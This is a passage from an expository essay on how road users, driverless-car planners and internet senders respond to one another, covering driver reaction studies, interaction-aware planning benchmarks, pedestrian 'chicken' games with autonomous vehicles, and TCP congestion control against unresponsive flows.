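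Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one driver changes first and the other changes later. In 70 pairs the second driver changes within two seconds, and in the other 30 the second driver takes longer. Counting from the first driver to the second gives 70 responses and 30 cases of no response, which the response share excludes. Counting the same pairs from the second driver to the first gives 100 preactive cases, because the first driver had already changed. The response share is therefore 70 / (70 + 100), or 41 percent, although 70 percent of the second drivers changed within two seconds.

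If all 100 had done so, the share would be 50 percent. It could hardly go higher when counted this way, however responsive the drivers were. Adding a thousand pairs in which the second driver never changed speed would not change the share.

Li and colleagues probably count both directions, though they don't make this entirely clear. In one passage they treat only the vehicle that changes first as the source of a possible response. Under that rule, no target could change before its source, so there would be no preactive cases and the share would be 100 percent. If they do count both directions, we can learn little from the 41 percent about how often drivers respond. A more useful figure, which the paper doesn't give, would be the share of all first changes that the other driver followed with a change within two seconds.

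The average also gives each dataset equal weight. Waymo supplied almost half of the events and had by far the lowest share, so weighting by number of events would lower the average to about 36 percent.

### Responses that come too fast

About 64 percent of the responses came within 400 milliseconds of the other vehicle's change. Li and colleagues treat two changes that close together as having no measurable order. Such a response time is also very fast for a person.

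Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, summarise older estimates of how long drivers take to brake: 0.7 to 0.75 seconds when they fully expect to brake, 1.25 seconds for ordinary signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for surprises. They also analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. They measured urgency by how fast the image of the vehicle ahead grows on the driver's retina relative to its size. If the image is growing by 20 percent a second, for example, a collision is about five seconds away at the current speeds. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the urgency reached a certain level, and sooner when the situation was more urgent.

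These were emergencies, and most of the encounters that Li and colleagues studied probably weren't. The lag they measure also includes the time the car takes to change speed after the driver presses or releases a pedal. It seems unlikely that most drivers notice a small change in another car's speed, decide what to do and noticeably change their own speed, all within 400 milliseconds.

Some of the quick responses may be slower reactions whose delays the method underestimates. Brake lights come on before a car has lost much speed, and an indicator can come on well before that, so the other driver may start to react before the measured change begins. Gentle changes in speed also take longer to reach the threshold than hard ones. If Ben accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared, he takes 0.6 seconds to reach it, while Ana, braking at 3 metres per second squared, takes 0.1. If she starts braking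 0.7 seconds after he starts to accelerate, his change registers at 0.6 seconds and hers at 0.8, so the method records a delay of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.7.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic often has no clear event from which to measure a driver's reaction time. It suggests measuring from when the evidence begins to contradict what the driver expected, which requires a model of those expectations.

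Drivers may also anticipate each other. Ana can see that the slip road is about to end and that Ben will have to move over, and Ben can see that she is close. Both may adjust at about the same moment, without waiting for the other to act. Or both may be reacting to something else, for example a queue ahead of them. The reference speed allows for bends and stop lines, but Li and colleagues don't mention any allowance for a third vehicle braking in front.

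The timing suggests that the two drivers' changes are usually connected. If they were unrelated, the second driver's changes would be spread fairly evenly over the two-second window, and about 20 percent would fall in the first 400 milliseconds. The figure would be somewhat higher because many events end before the two seconds are up, but still far below the observed 64 percent. The timing doesn't show whether one driver caused the other's change.

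### Forecasts that use the other car's path

Another approach uses models that predict where cars will go. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a model on recordings totalling 18 years of continuous driving. The model can forecast Ben's path over the next 15 seconds in two ways, either using only what has happened so far or also using the path that Ana goes on to take. The more the second forecast differs from the first, the more influence they attribute to Ana.

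They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ p(b | a) log₂ [p(b | a) / p(b)]

Here p(b) is the probability that Ben takes path b according to the first forecast, p(b | a) is its probability once the model has Ana's path a, and the sum runs over all of Ben's possible paths. Suppose the first forecast gives Ben an even chance of going ahead of Ana or dropping in behind her. Ana's actual path shows her keeping her speed, and with this information the model puts the chance that he drops behind at 90 percent. Then

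D = 0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

D would be 0 if her path had made no difference to the forecast, and 1 if it had left no uncertainty in the forecast.

Averaging D over all the paths Ana might take gives the pair's interactivity score. This score is symmetric, because Ana's path helps predict Ben's exactly as much as Ben's helps predict hers. So it can show that two paths are related, but not who is responding to whom.

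Knowing the other car's path reduced the model's average error by about 10 percent. But Tolstaya and colleagues also show a high-scoring pair of cars that were slowing down side by side for a traffic light, with neither driver responding to the other. One car slowing is evidence that the light has changed, and so that the other will slow too. The researchers acknowledge that the model can't distinguish correlation from causation.

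Researchers can still use the measure to search large collections for encounters worth a closer look, then check those encounters for traffic lights and other shared causes. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo recordings, reports much larger forecast shifts in a subset of interactive encounters than in the standard set.

*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes a variant that deletes one car from the scene and checks whether the forecast for the other changes. This is close to the definition of interaction, which compares a conflict with no conflict. The test would also pick out a driver who stops for every car regardless of what the car does.

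Other models assign roles to the two drivers. In *M2I*, Sun, Huang and colleagues treat one car as an influencer that behaves independently and the other as a reactor whose path depends on the influencer's. In the training recordings, they labeled the car that reached the shared point first as the influencer. They chose this rule because they regard causality in driving as an open problem. *FJMP* (Rowe, Ethier and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rule and extends the method to scenes with many cars. It removes loops, so if A influences B and B influences C, C can't influence A.

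The rule will sometimes get the roles backwards. If Ana slows down to let Ben in, and he speeds up because he sees her slowing, he reaches the merge first and is labelled the influencer, although he was responding to her. The roles also can't describe two drivers who adjust to each other. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* criticises this kind of assumption and proposes modelling the two drivers as a joint system. The labels may still improve forecasts, which is what the models are for, but they aren't evidence about who responded to whom.

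More data alone wouldn't solve the problem. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes that conditioning a forecast on an action doesn't by itself identify how others would respond to an action that wasn't taken. Drivers choose their actions for reasons. If Ana usually keeps her speed only when Ben already seems to be dropping back, recordings will show that Ben drops back when Ana keeps her speed. She can't infer from them what he would do if she kept her speed when he seemed determined to go first.

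### Two drivers in a linked simulator

An experiment can at least control how an encounter starts. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), nine pairs of people drove towards a point where their two lanes merged. Each person saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only the speed of their own. They could not see or hear each other. Their instructions were to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision, and neither driver had right of way.

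The cars began in a tunnel, where the drivers could watch them but not control them. Both drivers gained control once both cars had come out. The researchers varied the cars' starting positions and speeds to create 11 conditions, and in each one the cars would collide if neither driver did anything. Each pair drove every condition ten times, and across all pairs, 28 of the 990 merges ended in a collision.

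Who went first depended mostly on the starting conditions. In five of the ten conditions in which the cars started unequally, the same side went first in every merge without a collision, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth condition there was one exception, and in the other four the same side went first in a large majority of merges. In the statistical model that Siebinga and colleagues fitted, each extra metre by which a car would be ahead at the merge point, if both kept their speed, roughly tripled its driver's odds of going first. For the same projected lead, the faster driver was less likely to go first, because the faster car usually came out of the tunnel behind the other.

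Inferring drivers' character from recordings can therefore be misleading. Siebinga and colleagues mention an earlier study that labelled drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed to let it in. Some of the drivers labelled rude may simply have been further ahead.

Many drivers braked or accelerated as soon as they gained control, even when the cars started level and at the same speed. In most merges without a collision, one driver began by speeding up and the other by slowing down at about the same time, so neither could have been reacting to the other's first action. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that the drivers had watched the cars in the tunnel and formed compatible expectations about who would go first.

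Li and colleagues' method would class many of these merges as concurrent, so some of the concurrent events on real roads may arise the same way. The experiment probably exaggerates how common this is, because both drivers had time to decide in the tunnel and then gained control at the same instant. Each person also merged 110 times with the same partner and could have learned that partner's habits. But habits peculiar to one pair wouldn't explain why all nine pairs agreed in five of the conditions.

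Siebinga and colleagues measured the time from when the drivers gained control until the cars were no longer on a collision course. The median time was longest when neither car started with an advantage. At equal speeds, their model gives a time of about 1.6 seconds when the cars are level, and a quarter of a second less for every metre by which the driver who went first was ahead.

Drivers tended to choose a level of acceleration or braking and hold it until something prompted a new decision. Any method that identifies responsive drivers by changes in their speed can therefore miss some of them, because a driver may notice that the other car has slowed, see that her plan still works and carry on as before.

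Chen and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition*, build a similar idea into a prediction model. They assume that drivers first plan a path by anticipating what others will do, and then make small adjustments in reaction. If this is right, much of what a driver does because of other drivers happens before those drivers act.

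The experimenters set the starting positions and speeds in the linked simulator, so the results show how these affect who goes first. Both drivers then acted freely, which means the experiment doesn't isolate how one responds to the other's actions. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) compares a simulated pair of drivers with the people in this experiment. Replaying a simulated merge with one driver's actions changed would show only how the simulated partner responds, and a real driver might respond differently.

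An experimenter can test real drivers by scripting the controls of one car in advance. Siebinga and colleagues cite a simulator study by Shimojo and colleagues that did this, and object that it removes the negotiation between two people. The scripted car is unresponsive, and people may treat it differently from a driver who adjusts to them.

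## Driverless cars and the people around them

A driverless car's planner, the software that chooses its path, has to predict what other people will do. It can treat their paths as fixed or account for how they may change in response to the car. People nearby also predict what the car will do, and if they know that it always stops for them, they have less reason to give way.

### Why a cautious robot freezes

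In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the freezing robot problem, which can occur when a robot in a crowd treats everyone's path as fixed. The robot predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. If the crowd is dense enough, it finds no path that it rates as safe, so it stops or makes needless detours.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot expects people to keep walking as they are now, give or take 0.3 metres per second sideways. Five seconds from now, each person could be 1.5 metres to either side of the predicted position, so the robot has to avoid a band 3 metres wide. Two people walking 3 metres apart would then block a corridor 6 metres wide.

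Better predictions would narrow the range of places where a robot expects each person to be, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that the robot would still freeze in some crowds even if it predicted each person's path perfectly. If people approach shoulder to shoulder, the robot has to go all the way around them, even though they would have made room for it. During one run in a cafeteria, a robot that didn't expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way. A responsive person's path depends on what the robot does, so there is no single future path to predict.

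Trautman's alternative is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, so that the predicted paths bend around each other. The robot then follows its own part of the prediction. He compared several planners in 488 runs through a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements but assumed that nobody would make room for the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often, partly because sudden evasive movements are themselves dangerous.

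### Planning on the other driver's response

A car can go further and choose its actions for the effect they will have on other drivers. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a planner that does this. It chooses the car's actions, u_R, to maximise

R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R)).

Here R_R is the car's payoff, x₀ is the starting state of the road, and u_H* is the human driver's response to u_R. To predict that response, the researchers estimated drivers' preferences from how people drive and assumed that the driver chooses the best reply. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the approach as a leader-follower game, in which one player fixes an action and the other observes it before choosing.

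The planner produced several tactics that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. A study with human participants suggested that the car could change what people did.

The danger is that the driver may not respond. Suppose the driverless car merges 15 metres ahead of Ana at 10 metres per second, while she is driving at 15 metres per second. If she starts to brake after 1.5 seconds, the gap will have shrunk to 7.5 metres, and she can match the car's speed by braking fairly gently, at about 1.7 metres per second squared. If she is looking at her phone, she will hit the car after 3 seconds unless it speeds up. A planner that treated her as a moving obstacle would have merged behind her.

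In related work, Sadigh and colleagues rewarded the car for reducing its uncertainty about what kind of driver it is dealing with, as well as for making progress. For example, if Ana is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, the car has 1 bit of uncertainty. If it edges towards her lane and she slows down, the probability that she is attentive might rise to 90 percent, which would reduce the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. Recorded traffic doesn't allow small experiments like this.

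### What planners assume now

Planners built on each of these assumptions are still in use. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups them by how they combine prediction and planning. Many predict first and then plan around the prediction, as the freezing robot did. These work well in orderly traffic but tend to be too cautious elsewhere. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that led a widely used set of benchmarks for years, assumes every other car will keep its current velocity. Other planners work out everyone's movements together and often become overconfident because they assume other drivers will go along with the plan.

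Distelzweig and colleagues' own planner, BIBeR, is designed to avoid both faults. It starts with 128 possible paths for the car and five predicted paths for each nearby road user. In each of ten rounds, it takes each party in turn and gives more weight to the paths that would work out well for that party, given what the others will probably do. It does this by multiplying each path's weight by e^(cR), where R is the path's reward and c, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence in its model of that person's responses.

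Suppose the planner initially assigns equal probabilities to Ana braking and keeping her speed, and braking has a reward 1 higher for her. If c is 1, a single update raises the probability that she brakes to 73 percent. If c is 0.1, the probability rises only to about 52 percent. The planner sets c by checking whether Ana's movements so far fit its model of her responses better than they fit the original prediction. If she has been ignoring the car, c falls and the planner relies more on the original prediction. This guards against the failure in the merging example, but only if the car has had time to observe her.

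In simulated lane changes, BIBeR scored 70.0 out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort, compared with 63.4 for SPDM, a planner that chooses among the same kind of paths but ignores interaction. In a broader set of mostly routine scenes, BIBeR scored slightly lower than SPDM, 87.4 against 88.5. Accounting for how others will respond thus seems to help mainly when the car needs their cooperation. These are research planners, and the software in commercial cars may work differently.

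### Testing a car in simulated traffic

These scores depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. A developer who tests a planner in simulation has to decide whether the other cars will respond to it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes both options in nuPlan, the simulator behind the benchmarks. If the traffic doesn't respond, the simulator replays a recording, and the other cars repeat what they did in it whatever the test car does. If the test car brakes where the original driver didn't, the car behind may run into it.

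The other option is the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following the car ahead. In its standard form, a simulated driver accelerates at

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the driver's speed, v₀ the speed they would like, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap they want. The formula has no term for cars in other lanes, so the driver ignores someone trying to merge and then often brakes too hard once they have done so. Neither option makes pedestrians or cyclists respond. The developers decided against this because such road users are often uncooperative and therefore hard to model.

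In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) added a third kind of traffic using SMART, a model that learns from recordings to predict each road user's next movement and can respond to cars in any lane. They then tested 14 planners. The table gives some results on a standard set of scenes. The replay scores come from earlier papers.

| Planner | How it works | Replayed traffic | Car-following traffic | Learned traffic |
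|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Fixed rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF | Learned by imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Recorded human path | Repeats what the driver did | 94 | 80 | 76 |

The two planners that learned by imitating human drivers score 12 or 13 points lower in learned traffic than in replayed traffic. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the planner of that name, also found that imitation planners have trouble when the other cars respond. The CaRL planner was trained in simulation on the results of its own actions, and its score drops by only 4 points.

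The last row gives the result of repeating a human driver's recorded path, which is an unresponsive strategy. The path suited the traffic on the day it was recorded, but when the other cars behave differently, the recording can't adjust as the driver would have. The row therefore doesn't show that human drivers are worse than PDM-Closed.

Nearly every planner scored lower in learned traffic than in car-following traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that simulated drivers in car-following traffic leave large gaps and yield early, which makes driving easier for the planner. But many planners did better with learned traffic in lane changes and some turns, because drivers in neighbouring lanes could respond to the planner's car. Even CaRL struggled with lane changes in dense traffic. It scored 66 with car-following traffic, which it had trained with, and 29 with learned traffic, but these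 scores come from only ten scenes.

Results also vary between learned traffic models. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the same planners with a different learned model. On a set of hard scenes that both teams used, their scores match to within about a point or two with car-following traffic, but differ by more with learned traffic.

| Planner | Car-following traffic (both teams) | Learned traffic (Hagedorn) | Learned traffic (Peng) |
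|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75–76 | 74 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68–69 | 63 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59–60 | 58 | 73 |
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 86 |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in one version and loses by 8 in the other. Peng and colleagues conclude that realistic traffic shows the strengths of learned planners. The last row suggests another explanation, because a recorded path can score 86 only if the traffic around it stays close to the recording. In Peng and colleagues' simulation, only the cars most involved with the test car respond, and the rest replay the recording. This probably favours planners that imitate the recorded drivers.

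It is hard to say which version is closer to real traffic. Over 8 seconds, SMART's simulated cars are on average 0.75 metres from where the real cars went, compared with 9.6 metres for the car-following rule. These distances measure how well each method reproduces what happened, but not how well it predicts what people would have done if the car had acted differently.

### Crossing in front of a car that always stops

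Suppose everyone knows a car will stop for them. Millard-Ball (2018) analysed this situation in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* as a game of Chicken between a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. The payoffs below are illustrative and measured in seconds lost. Waiting takes 10 seconds, and a collision is as bad for the pedestrian as losing a million seconds, or about 12 days.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
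|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | Pedestrian 0, car −10 | Pedestrian −1,000,000, car −100,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian −10, car −10 | Pedestrian −10, car 0 |

Each side prefers going first to waiting, and waiting to colliding. Let q be the probability that the car fails to stop when the pedestrian steps out. She loses an average of 1,000,000q seconds by crossing and 10 seconds by waiting, so she should cross only if q is below 1 in 100,000.

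With human drivers, the risk may well be higher than that. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary of the argument, Millard-Ball says that pedestrians on most streets yield even when they have right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. That possibility makes them yield to careful drivers too. A driverless car is neither drunk nor distracted, and its makers program it to obey the law and avoid collisions. If it has enough room to brake, q is close to zero and the pedestrian should cross whenever she likes. She can ignore the car because she knows it will respond to her, much as a driver at the bridge can keep going if everyone else always stops.

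Millard-Ball expects this to slow driverless cars in city centres. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he says that for a passenger it would be like driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Driverless cars could also exploit one another by cutting in front of cars that can be relied on to brake. His other example is the end of the Super Bowl, an American football final. If each of 70,000 spectators told their car to creep along the block until they came out, nobody would be able to leave.

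Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three ways Millard-Ball thinks cities might develop. In the first, pedestrians take over the centre, and cars drop their passengers at the edge. In the second, governments put up fences and fine people who cross illegally. In the third, people keep driving themselves because human drivers get through the city faster than driverless cars. The third outcome limits the first, since pedestrians can't safely step out in front of cars if many still have human drivers.

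The game leaves out some reasons people may wait, such as politeness or distrust of the car's sensors. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compared four game-theoretic models and found that the interactions did not match the Nash equilibrium, the outcome the theory predicts. Millard-Ball's prediction could still hold, because it requires only that pedestrians notice the car always stops and see a benefit in going first.

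### Do people exploit cautious cars?

Deb and colleagues used a questionnaire in 2017 and Madigan and colleagues analysed video in 2019, and both found some evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of cars that always yield. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what people would do in the street, and people's behaviour may change as they get used to the cars.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a small self-driving vehicle that doesn't always yield. They asked 27 people to cross in front of it 20 times each while it carried a human passenger. Twice a second, the vehicle checked whether it and the pedestrian were on course to reach the same point at the same time. If so, it chose between full speed and half speed.

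The vehicle chose its actions using a model called Sequential Chicken, in which two players repeatedly decide whether to slow down as they approach each other. In the solution, each player chooses at random and is more likely to yield as they get closer. Each player always might not yield, which gives the other a reason to yield.

In a single round, the size of the threat depends on how much time a collision wastes. Suppose a player who yields loses d seconds whatever the other does, a player who goes loses nothing if the other yields, and both lose C seconds if they collide. If the other player goes with probability g, a player loses gC seconds on average by going and d seconds by yielding. The two losses are equal when g = d/C. If d is 1, each player goes 1 percent of the time when C is 100 and a third of the time when C is 3.

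Soni and Fox set C to 100 seconds for the vehicle, but the pedestrians behaved as though a collision were only as bad as losing 3 seconds. People surely care far more than that about a real collision, so the participants were probably weighing something else. Soni and Fox suggest that they wanted to avoid the discomfort of the vehicle coming too close. Or they may have known that it wouldn't hit them. Earlier experiments in virtual reality, where a collision doesn't hurt, also gave lower values of C than one would expect in real life.

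The pedestrians went first in 57 percent of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43 percent. The experimenter started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost, which pushed the results towards an even split, so these figures don't measure how often people would give way on a real street. The vehicle also moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to under a third of normal walking speed. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yields, so we can't tell how much the threat changed people's behaviour.

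In three crossings, the passenger made an emergency stop by releasing a handle. All three participants said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safety feature. Millard-Ball predicts this behaviour, although three cases are too few to show how common it would be.

### Can a safe car pose a threat?

The emergency stops also show why it is hard to make cars more assertive. Soni and Fox could make their vehicle threaten to keep going because they had hidden pedestrians from the systems that normally stop it for obstacles. They call this a severe risk and relied on the passenger to prevent it. A car on a public road needs an emergency brake that works for everyone, so it cannot commit to keep going the way a driver in a game of chicken can by throwing away the steering wheel. Pedestrians who know about the brake can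 ignore the car's assertive driving and wait for it to stop.

Soni and Fox reply that a car can threaten people who step out in front of it with something milder than a collision. It can come uncomfortably close, or not slow down until it has to. A small penalty that is nearly certain can deter people as well as a large one that is very unlikely. In the crosswalk example, discomfort worse than a 10-second wait would be enough. The objection is that driving close to people leaves less room for error, and that someone who hasn't seen the car, or can't move quickly, bears the risk without being able to respond.

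The law could deter pedestrians without any threat from the car. In the same example, if police fined 1 in 100 people who stepped out illegally, a fine worth 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of a person's time would cancel the benefit of crossing. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) similarly changes the payoffs in a game between a cyclist and a driverless car so that, in equilibrium, the cyclist yields and the car goes. Fines can't deter pedestrians who have right of way, but the car has to stop for them anyway.

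## Internet traffic that does not slow down under congestion

Unlike drivers and pedestrians, who can usually see whom they are dealing with, computers that share an internet link can detect each other's traffic only from what happens to their own.

A computer sends data in packets, usually of no more than 1,500 bytes each. Machines called routers pass each packet from one internet link to the next. If packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in a queue, and when the queue is full, the router drops any more that arrive. A stream of packets from one program to another is called a flow.

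Many flows use TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol. The receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, so the sender can tell when one is missing. The sender's congestion window limits how many packets it can have in transit at once. In the classic form of TCP, the sender halves this window after a loss and otherwise raises it by one packet per round trip, the time for a packet to reach the receiver and the acknowledgement to come back. For example, if a sender loses a packet when its window is 16 packets, the window falls to 8 and takes eight round trips to return to 16.

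Network engineers call a flow responsive if it slows down when losses rise, and unresponsive if it doesn't. The words mean nearly the same thing for strategies, because losses depend largely on how much others send. But a TCP sender reacts to loss regardless of its cause, so it also slows down when a bad radio link corrupts a packet. Some programs instead add more redundant data as losses rise, so that the receiver can reconstruct what is missing. Their strategy responds to others, but it makes congestion worse, and engineers don't count it as responsive.

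### One constant flow among three that slow down

Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated three TCP flows sharing a link with one flow that sent at a constant rate regardless of congestion. The TCP flows had unlimited data to send. The link carried 1.5 megabits per second (Mbps), and the routers handled packets in order of arrival.

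When the constant flow sends little, the TCP flows use almost all of the link. As it sends more, it gets a correspondingly larger share, because the TCP flows keep losing packets and slowing down. At 1.2 Mbps, it would take roughly four-fifths of the link and leave the TCP flows about 0.1 Mbps each. If it sends as much as the link can carry, the TCP flows get almost nothing.

A router can prevent this by keeping a separate queue for each flow and taking packets from the queues in turn. The constant flow then gets about a quarter of the link however much it sends, and the TCP flows share the rest.

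### Packets that use up a link and never arrive

Equal scheduling does not prevent a flow from wasting capacity on packets that are dropped later. In another set of simulations, the constant flow's packets must cross a second link after the shared one. This link carries only 128 kilobits per second, about 9 percent of the shared link's capacity. The TCP packets take a different route from that point. If the constant flow sends 1 Mbps, the next router drops most of its packets after they have used capacity on the shared link that the TCP flows could have used.

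Floyd and Fall call this congestion collapse from undelivered packets. In a congestion collapse, the network does less useful work as its load increases. An earlier kind occurred in the mid-1980s, when TCP senders retransmitted packets that were still in transit or had already arrived. Better timers and congestion control largely fixed that. The newer kind ends when the load falls, but until then it can waste most of a link's bandwidth.

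With one constant flow and three TCP flows, equal scheduling also prevents most of the waste, because the constant flow can't use more than a quarter of the shared link. Floyd and Fall then tested three constant flows and one TCP flow. Useful traffic on the shared link fell to 10 percent of normal when the router handled packets in order of arrival, and to 35 percent with equal scheduling. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same figures.

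| Share of the link's capacity | Order of arrival | Equal scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Constant flows take | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| Constant flows deliver | 9% | 9% |
| TCP flow delivers | Almost nothing | 25% |
| Total delivered, by this arithmetic | About 9% | About 34% |
| Total delivered, in the simulation | 10% | 35% |

The router that schedules the shared link gives each flow a fair turn, regardless of which packets the next router will drop. The more constant flows there are, the more turns are wasted. With nine constant flows and one TCP flow, the same arithmetic gives about 19 percent. Floyd and Fall point out that the result would be essentially the same if the constant senders had paid for their share of the first link. To avoid the waste, either the senders must slow down when their packets don't arrive, or the network must keep packets out until there is room for them along the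 whole path.

Simulations in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control* suggest that many kinds of network can tolerate aggressive senders, and that effective use of erasure coding, which adds redundant data, can bring the amount delivered close to the optimum. These results are more optimistic than those of Floyd and Fall, whose layout had a very narrow second link that made the waste especially large. The outcome therefore depends on the layout of the network and on what the aggressive senders transmit.

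### How losses should affect the sending rate

A router has to identify unresponsive flows before it can penalise them. To identify them, Floyd and Fall start from how much a TCP flow should slow down when losses rise.

Suppose a TCP sender loses one packet each time its window reaches W. The window falls to W/2 and climbs back over W/2 round trips, so it averages ¾W packets per round trip. Between losses the sender transmits about ½W × ¾W = ⅜W² packets. The loss rate p is one packet in that many:

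p ≈ 8 / (3W²), so W ≈ √(8 / (3p)).

If each packet has B bytes and a round trip takes R seconds, the average sending rate in bytes per second is

T = ¾W × B / R ≈ 1.22 × B / (R√p).

The sending rate is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the loss rate, so when the loss rate is four times as high, the sending rate is half as high. For example, a sender whose window peaks at 16 packets averages 12 packets per round trip and sends about 96 between losses, a loss rate of about 1 percent. If its window peaks at 8, it averages 6 packets per round trip and sends about 24 between losses, a loss rate of about 4 percent.

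The formula gives an upper limit for TCP senders, many of which send more slowly for other reasons. It assumes that losses are spread out. At loss rates above about 16 percent, the window is so small that a sender often has to wait for a timer to expire before resending, and the formula greatly overestimates its rate.

### The test for unresponsive flows

Floyd and Fall propose that, during congestion, a router should label a fast flow unresponsive and restrict it if the loss rate has more than quadrupled but the flow still arrives at 90 percent or more of its earlier rate. The router would lift the restriction if, after a rise in losses, the flow's rate fell to half or less of what it was when the restriction began.

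Suppose three flows are each arriving at 800 kilobits per second when losses rise from 1 percent to 5 percent. The formula predicts that a TCP flow would slow by a factor of √5, to about 358 kilobits per second.

| Flow | Rate after losses rise | Share of earlier rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 44% | None |
| B | 700 | 88% | None |
| C | 760 | 95% | Unresponsive |

Flow B passes even though it slowed down much less than TCP would have. The lenient 90 percent threshold protects flows that respond weakly or late, but a sender designed around the rule could slow down just enough to pass.

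The test works only if a flow's packet losses happen to rise. If they stay constant, the router can't tell whether the flow would slow down in response to more losses. Floyd and Fall therefore suggest an active version, in which the router deliberately drops more of one flow's packets during congestion and checks whether that flow slows down. This gives better evidence, but it also harms flows that turn out to be responsive.

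Floyd and Fall foresee several ways in which a router could misjudge a flow:

- The amount a sender has to transmit may change for its own reasons. A video may reach a busier scene just as losses rise, which makes a responsive sender look unresponsive.
- The flow may be reacting mainly to congestion at another router.
- Another router may have dropped some of its packets earlier on the path, so the rate at which they arrive isn't the rate at which the sender transmits them.
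- A flow with a long round trip reacts late, and a short measurement may end before it does.

The test also creates an incentive to start too fast. A sender that opens at 2 Mbps and drops to 1 Mbps when losses rise has responded correctly, but it may still have far more bandwidth than its neighbours. Two further tests address this: one compares a flow's rate with the maximum the formula allows for TCP, and the other identifies flows that take a disproportionate share of bandwidth, whether or not they respond to congestion. But the formula requires the round-trip time, which the router doesn't know, and a flow with a short round trip can legitimately be much faster than the others.

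A sender can also get more bandwidth by splitting one transfer into several TCP flows. If it uses four equal flows and one loses a packet, only that flow halves its rate, so the total falls by an eighth instead of a half. Each flow is as responsive as any other TCP flow, but a router could detect the splitting by grouping packets by source and destination address.

### Why the penalty has to come from the network

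At the bridge, going without looking stops being worthwhile once enough other drivers do it, but a link that handles packets in order of arrival has no such limit. A sender that slows down when nobody else does gets almost no bandwidth, so it has a reason not to slow down whatever the others do, even though everyone does worse if they all do this. Papadimitriou, Welzl and colleagues (2011), in *Open Research Issues in Internet Congestion Control*, write that congestion control "depends on parties acting against their own interests". This applies to receivers too, because honestly reporting losses slows their own downloads.

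Floyd and Fall describe TCP flows as cooperating to share a scarce resource, and they cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* on the conditions under which cooperation lasts. People who deal with each other repeatedly can stop cooperating with someone who takes advantage of them, but a TCP sender can't identify which flow caused its losses, and retaliating by sending faster would harm every flow on the link. Floyd and Fall conclude that the incentive to cooperate has to come from the network.

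A router can apply a cautious penalty, which limits an unresponsive flow to what a responsive one gets, or a harsher one, which gives it less. The harsher penalty makes slowing down the better choice, but does more damage when the router mistakes a responsive flow for an unresponsive one. Scheduling flows equally, without a penalty, may encourage them not to slow down, because a flow gets its full share only if it always has packets waiting in the queue.

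Since senders can't negotiate, they also need a common rule for how much to send. *Contracts* (2025) describes such rules as agreements that translate a signal every sender can observe, such as the loss rate, into a target rate. A sender doesn't know how many flows it is competing with, but if all flows on a link follow the same formula and have the same loss rate, they arrive at the same target. The choice of formula affects how much the loss rate rises when capacity falls. Under the square-root formula, halving a link's capacity quadruples the loss rate, because each flow halves its rate only when the loss rate is four times as high.

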